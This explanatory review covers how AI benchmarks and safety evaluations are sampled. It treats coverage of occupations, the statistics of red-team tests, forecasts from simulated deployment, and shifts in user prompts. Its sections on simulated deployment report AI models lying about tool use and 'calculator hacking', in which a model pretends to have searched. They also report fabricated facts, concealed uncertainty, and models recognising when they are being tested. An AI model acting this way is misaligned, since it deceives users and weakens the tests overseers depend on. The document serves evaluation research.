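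| Method | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define a range of tasks and deliberately pick items from it | 55.2% |
| Keep every item that meets set rules | 46.2% |
| Use whatever was easy to get (convenience sampling) | 27.0% |
| Draw items at random, with or without strata | 17.1% |

The figure for convenience sampling may be too low. Elsewhere, the paper reports that 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience sampling and "another 27.0%" used it in part, which would total 39.3%.

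Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark built from AIME, an American mathematics examination that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a high score gives little information about how a model handles awkward numbers. Randomly sampling the examination questions wouldn't fix this, because the sample would still represent only examinations. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-life tasks. About 43% reused items from earlier benchmarks and so inherited their gaps. Only 16% reported any uncertainty estimate or statistical test.

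The review doesn't cover benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and some of those are widely used. Its percentages are also approximate, because most papers had one main reviewer. On 46 papers that were reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Which kinds of work do agent benchmarks cover?

An agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, for example by searching websites or editing files. Developers promote agents as a help at work, so it is natural to compare agent tests with the labour market. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared the 72,342 tasks in 43 agent benchmarks with the 1,016 occupations in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs.

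The benchmarks cluster in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Other fields where most work is digital get very little attention.

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks also test a narrow range of activities. Many of their tasks involve getting information or working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how much the activity matters in it. Few tasks involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

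To get these figures, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 each task description with a list of O*NET categories and asked for every category that applied. To save money, they took tasks from large benchmarks in batches of five until new batches added hardly any new categories. This left 10,288 tasks, including 300 of the 16,833 in WorkArena and all 120 in a planning benchmark. Big, repetitive benchmarks therefore count for much less in the table than their size would suggest. One task can also count towards several fields, which is probably why the shares are out of 19,179 examples rather than 10,288.

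The paper gives two accounts of how people checked the mapping. In the main text, two annotators looked at 90 tasks, and agreement was about 90%. In an appendix, three graduate students looked at 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with GPT-5 on 92% to 93%. The students judged whether GPT-5's answer was appropriate, which is an easier standard to meet than matching a label they had chosen themselves. Some tasks have no single right answer, such as building a music recommendation system, which could belong to media or to computing.

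If a tenth of the 19,179 examples are in the wrong field, there are about 1,900 errors, far more than the roughly 270 examples in management. Management's 1.4% share could therefore be quite inaccurate, though errors on that scale are unlikely to explain the concentration in computing.

A larger problem is that employment figures show how much of the economy the benchmarks leave out, but not which work people give to agents. If programmers use agents far more than managers do, a benchmark made up mostly of programming tasks may match current use better than one weighted by employment. Telling which matches better would require records of what people ask agents to do.

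### Are programming tests a guide to other work?

There is a good case that programming tests are useful even to people who don't program. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, software can do tasks in many fields, so an agent that writes good software can also help with accounting or engineering. A computer can check whether a program works, which lowers the cost of large, reliable tests. A test can also overstate accuracy and still rank models almost correctly, as the original ImageNet test images did. Programming tests could likewise rank models for other work if models that program well also tend to do that work well.

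Performance on programming tests may not predict performance on management and legal work, which often has unclear goals and results that take a long time to check. Most programming tests have neither feature. Wang and colleagues analysed records of agents at work and found that the agents did best on self-contained activities and had more trouble finding information and coordinating with others.

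Tsymboi and colleagues measured how training a model on one skill affects its other skills. They further trained three copies of the same model, rewarding each for a different skill.

| Further training | Requests from company staff | Following instructions (Russian) | Using tools (Russian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 78.7 | 58.2 |
| General conversation | 70.7 | 77.3 | 55.6 |
| Following instructions | 64.3 | 82.7 | 59.8 |
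| Using tools | 62.7 | 78.4 | 66.7 |

Each copy improved most on the skill it was trained on, and its scores on the other skills mostly stayed flat or fell. But training on instructions also raised the score on a public conversation test from 92.5 to 94.9. The experiment didn't include programming, and more or better general training could still improve a model at everything together. The results suggest that a programming score is a weaker guide to other work when the developer has trained the model specifically for programming.

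### What does a clean safety test show?

In a red-team evaluation, people or programs send a model prompts designed to provoke harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the prompts in two such benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from ordinary chatbot users. On a measure based on shared words, the average similarity was 0.18 between benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and ordinary messages. On a measure that uses a neural network to compare meaning, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055.

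Some of this gap is expected, because requests for harmful help cover less than everything people chat about. The gap also isn't necessarily a fault. Kaur points out that real use includes deliberate attacks, and the benchmarks could be close to those attacks, as their designers intend, even if they are far from ordinary messages. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

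If the test prompts have no link to real ones, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in real use, because the model might fail only on a kind of prompt that the test never includes.

Even a perfectly representative test can be too small to measure how often rare harms occur. AdvBench, for example, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, an evaluator still can't tell whether its harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%.

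chance of 520 clean results at a harm rate of 0.1% = 0.999^520 = 59%

chance of 520 clean results at a harm rate of 0.05% = 0.9995^520 = 77%

The ratio of the two is 0.77, so an evaluator who thought both rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a 44% chance. The clean result does support an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate, by the same calculation as the rule of three.

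The same test is informative for more common harms. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. Kaur calculates how many clean results would shift the odds tenfold.

| Harm rates to tell apart | Clean results needed |
|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 460,514 |

These numbers assume independent prompts, but many benchmarks contain families of prompts written from one template.

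Evaluators also need to say what they are counting. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led its Claude 2 model to produce a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't work out the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

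A skilled attacker can provide more evidence than a long list of fixed prompts. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a red-team campaign breaks 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones. If one campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If the campaign instead broke 85% of safe models, the odds would rise by only half. The value of a failed attack therefore depends on how often the same attack works on safe models, a rate developers rarely report. A campaign in which each prompt builds on the last counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

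### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make safety tests representative by building them from its users' conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. Keep the conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
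2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Use another model as a grader to measure how often each listed kind occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about using tools.

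The researchers compared these forecasts with forecasts based on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The comparison covered nine kinds of forbidden content across three model changes. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

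Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the Wilson intervals for the simulation (67% to 99%) and Challenging Prompts (29% to 77%) overlap. But the methods disagreed in five cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of those concerned extremist content. Challenging Prompts had produced none from any model and so predicted no change. The simulation's rates were between 0.7 and 1.9 per 100,000 replies, which probably means a few replies each time, so it may have been right partly by chance. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

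Unrepresentative prompts can also change how a model behaves, because it may act differently if it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for the simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

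### Where the forecasts went wrong

A simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score over all categories was slightly worse. The researchers' planned test did not support the claim that simulation is better (p = 0.66).

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
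|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was most useful when behaviour changed. It did better than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. But nobody knows before a release which categories will change, so a developer can't use the simulation only where it does better. The overall result also depends heavily on a few common behaviours. With fabricated facts left out of the average, the simulation would have scored better than the old rates.

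The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, the researchers let GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulation. An accurate simulation should have reproduced the real rates, but this one often didn't. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect they generated replies with different software from that used in production, and say they have since fixed the problem.

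The team registered a first set of forecasts in March 2026. After GPT-5.4 came out, they improved the method and registered new forecasts before looking at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the comparison figures. They report all three versions, and the simulation did not convincingly beat the old rates in any of them.

The study also left out a lot of traffic:

- temporary chats, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models
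- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- software that connects to the models directly
- Codex, OpenAI's programming agent
- OpenAI's own employees
- conversations with attached files

The results describe the remaining data, which is mostly people chatting without attachments. Use by companies and agents may produce different failures, and agents are harder to simulate because they change files and contact other systems. In a separate experiment, the researchers used about 120,000 records of employees' work with Codex and had a language model imitate the tools' responses. Another model, asked to pick the real record from each pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one company's programmers.

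Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 64% of comparisons, the forecasts from public chats still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, a little better than chance.

### Common failures and rare ones

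A random sample of traffic is the best way to measure failures that happen fairly often. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations, a sample of a million will contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth. The sample will also include situations that no test writer would have thought of. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. After the model's release, the researchers established that the automatic search would have found the problem beforehand.

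A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. If the failure is serious enough, such as useful help with a biological weapon, developers can't wait for it to turn up by chance and have to write prompts that are likely to cause it. One harmful answer then proves that the failure is possible, which may be enough to delay a release even if almost no user would ever ask for such help.

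Prompts chosen to find failures can't show how often those failures will happen, because nobody knows how much more common such prompts are in the test than in use. They can also miss failures. The extremist content that Challenging Prompts never produced occurred in real conversations, at rates of up to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. This may be because prompts that made earlier models fail don't always make a new model fail.

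Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it with weights, as with the coverage samples described earlier. This works only if the old conversations contain relevant prompts. If a new model can use a tool that its predecessor lacked, the old conversations will not include requests to use it.

### When the users change

Even a sample of real prompts goes out of date, and it may not represent other users. Seegmiller and Preum studied both problems using WildChat in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026). They compared prompts from different months, from groups of users who differed in when they started and how often they wrote, and from different cities and states. Their main measure of similarity is close to 1 for samples with the same mix of prompts, and random samples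 from the whole collection scored 0.96.

They also trained small models on one group's prompts and compared them with models trained on prompts that matched the test. GPT-4o judged which model's answer was better.

| Training prompts came from | Similarity to test prompts | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Another group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
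| Another place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The "73% average loss" in the paper's summary is the average share of comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in performance. A model can lose a comparison by a small margin.

The similarity scores don't predict the losses well. Prompts from other users were more similar to the test prompts than prompts from earlier months were, yet they led to twice as many losses. One likely reason is that both models in the comparison over time had trained on the same early months, while the other comparisons had no such overlap. The study covers only English prompts and models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so its loss rates may not apply to the much larger models that most people use. But the differences between the prompts don't depend on model size, and they are large enough that a test built from Californian prompts could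 be a poor test for users in Tokyo.

Newer tests help with changes over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tested 19 models on 12 datasets with dated questions. Older results predicted near-future performance less well than recent ones and led to more large errors. Taking the dates into account also made evaluators more likely to pick the model that later did best.

### Sampling a company's own traffic

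A company that runs its own model can build a test from its own requests, but a random sample of them may be repetitive. Tsymboi and colleagues work at T-Tech, where more than 200 internal applications send requests to language models. Most requests come from templates, in which a program fills a few blanks in a fixed text, so a random sample is full of near-copies. The team compared ways of choosing test prompts from about 100,000 requests a month. The distances in the last two columns of the table are zero if the sample has the same mix as the traffic.

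| Method | Variety of prompts | Distance from real mix of applications | Distance from real mix of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.653 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Always add the most unusual prompt | 0.944 | 0.683 | 0.019 |
| Sample by template | 0.953 | 0.281 | 0.015 |

The template method hides the parts of requests that vary, groups requests whose remaining text is nearly the same, and picks diverse examples from each group. The number it picks is proportional to the square root of the group's size. A template with 10,000 requests therefore gets ten times as many test prompts as one with 100, instead of a hundred times as many.

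The mix of applications that Tsymboi and colleagues' method produces is much further from the real mix than a random sample's would be, so their claim that it adds variety without sacrificing representativeness is too generous. The method is still a sensible compromise. The company knows how many requests each template receives, so it could weight the results to recover an average for the real mix.

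Some companies can't let evaluators read users' requests. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system for a set of office programs with hundreds of millions of users. After each session, a language model inside the protected system describes the request using a fixed list of properties, and only this description leaves the system. Daily counts of the properties, singly and in pairs, show when the mix of requests is changing. The developers also use the counts to generate artificial requests, including a set of 450 that follows the real shares while covering every listed property, even the rare ones. Evaluators can then test on requests close to the current mix without seeing users' conversations. But the artificial requests can reflect only properties on the list, so a new kind of request could become common before anyone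 adds it to the test.
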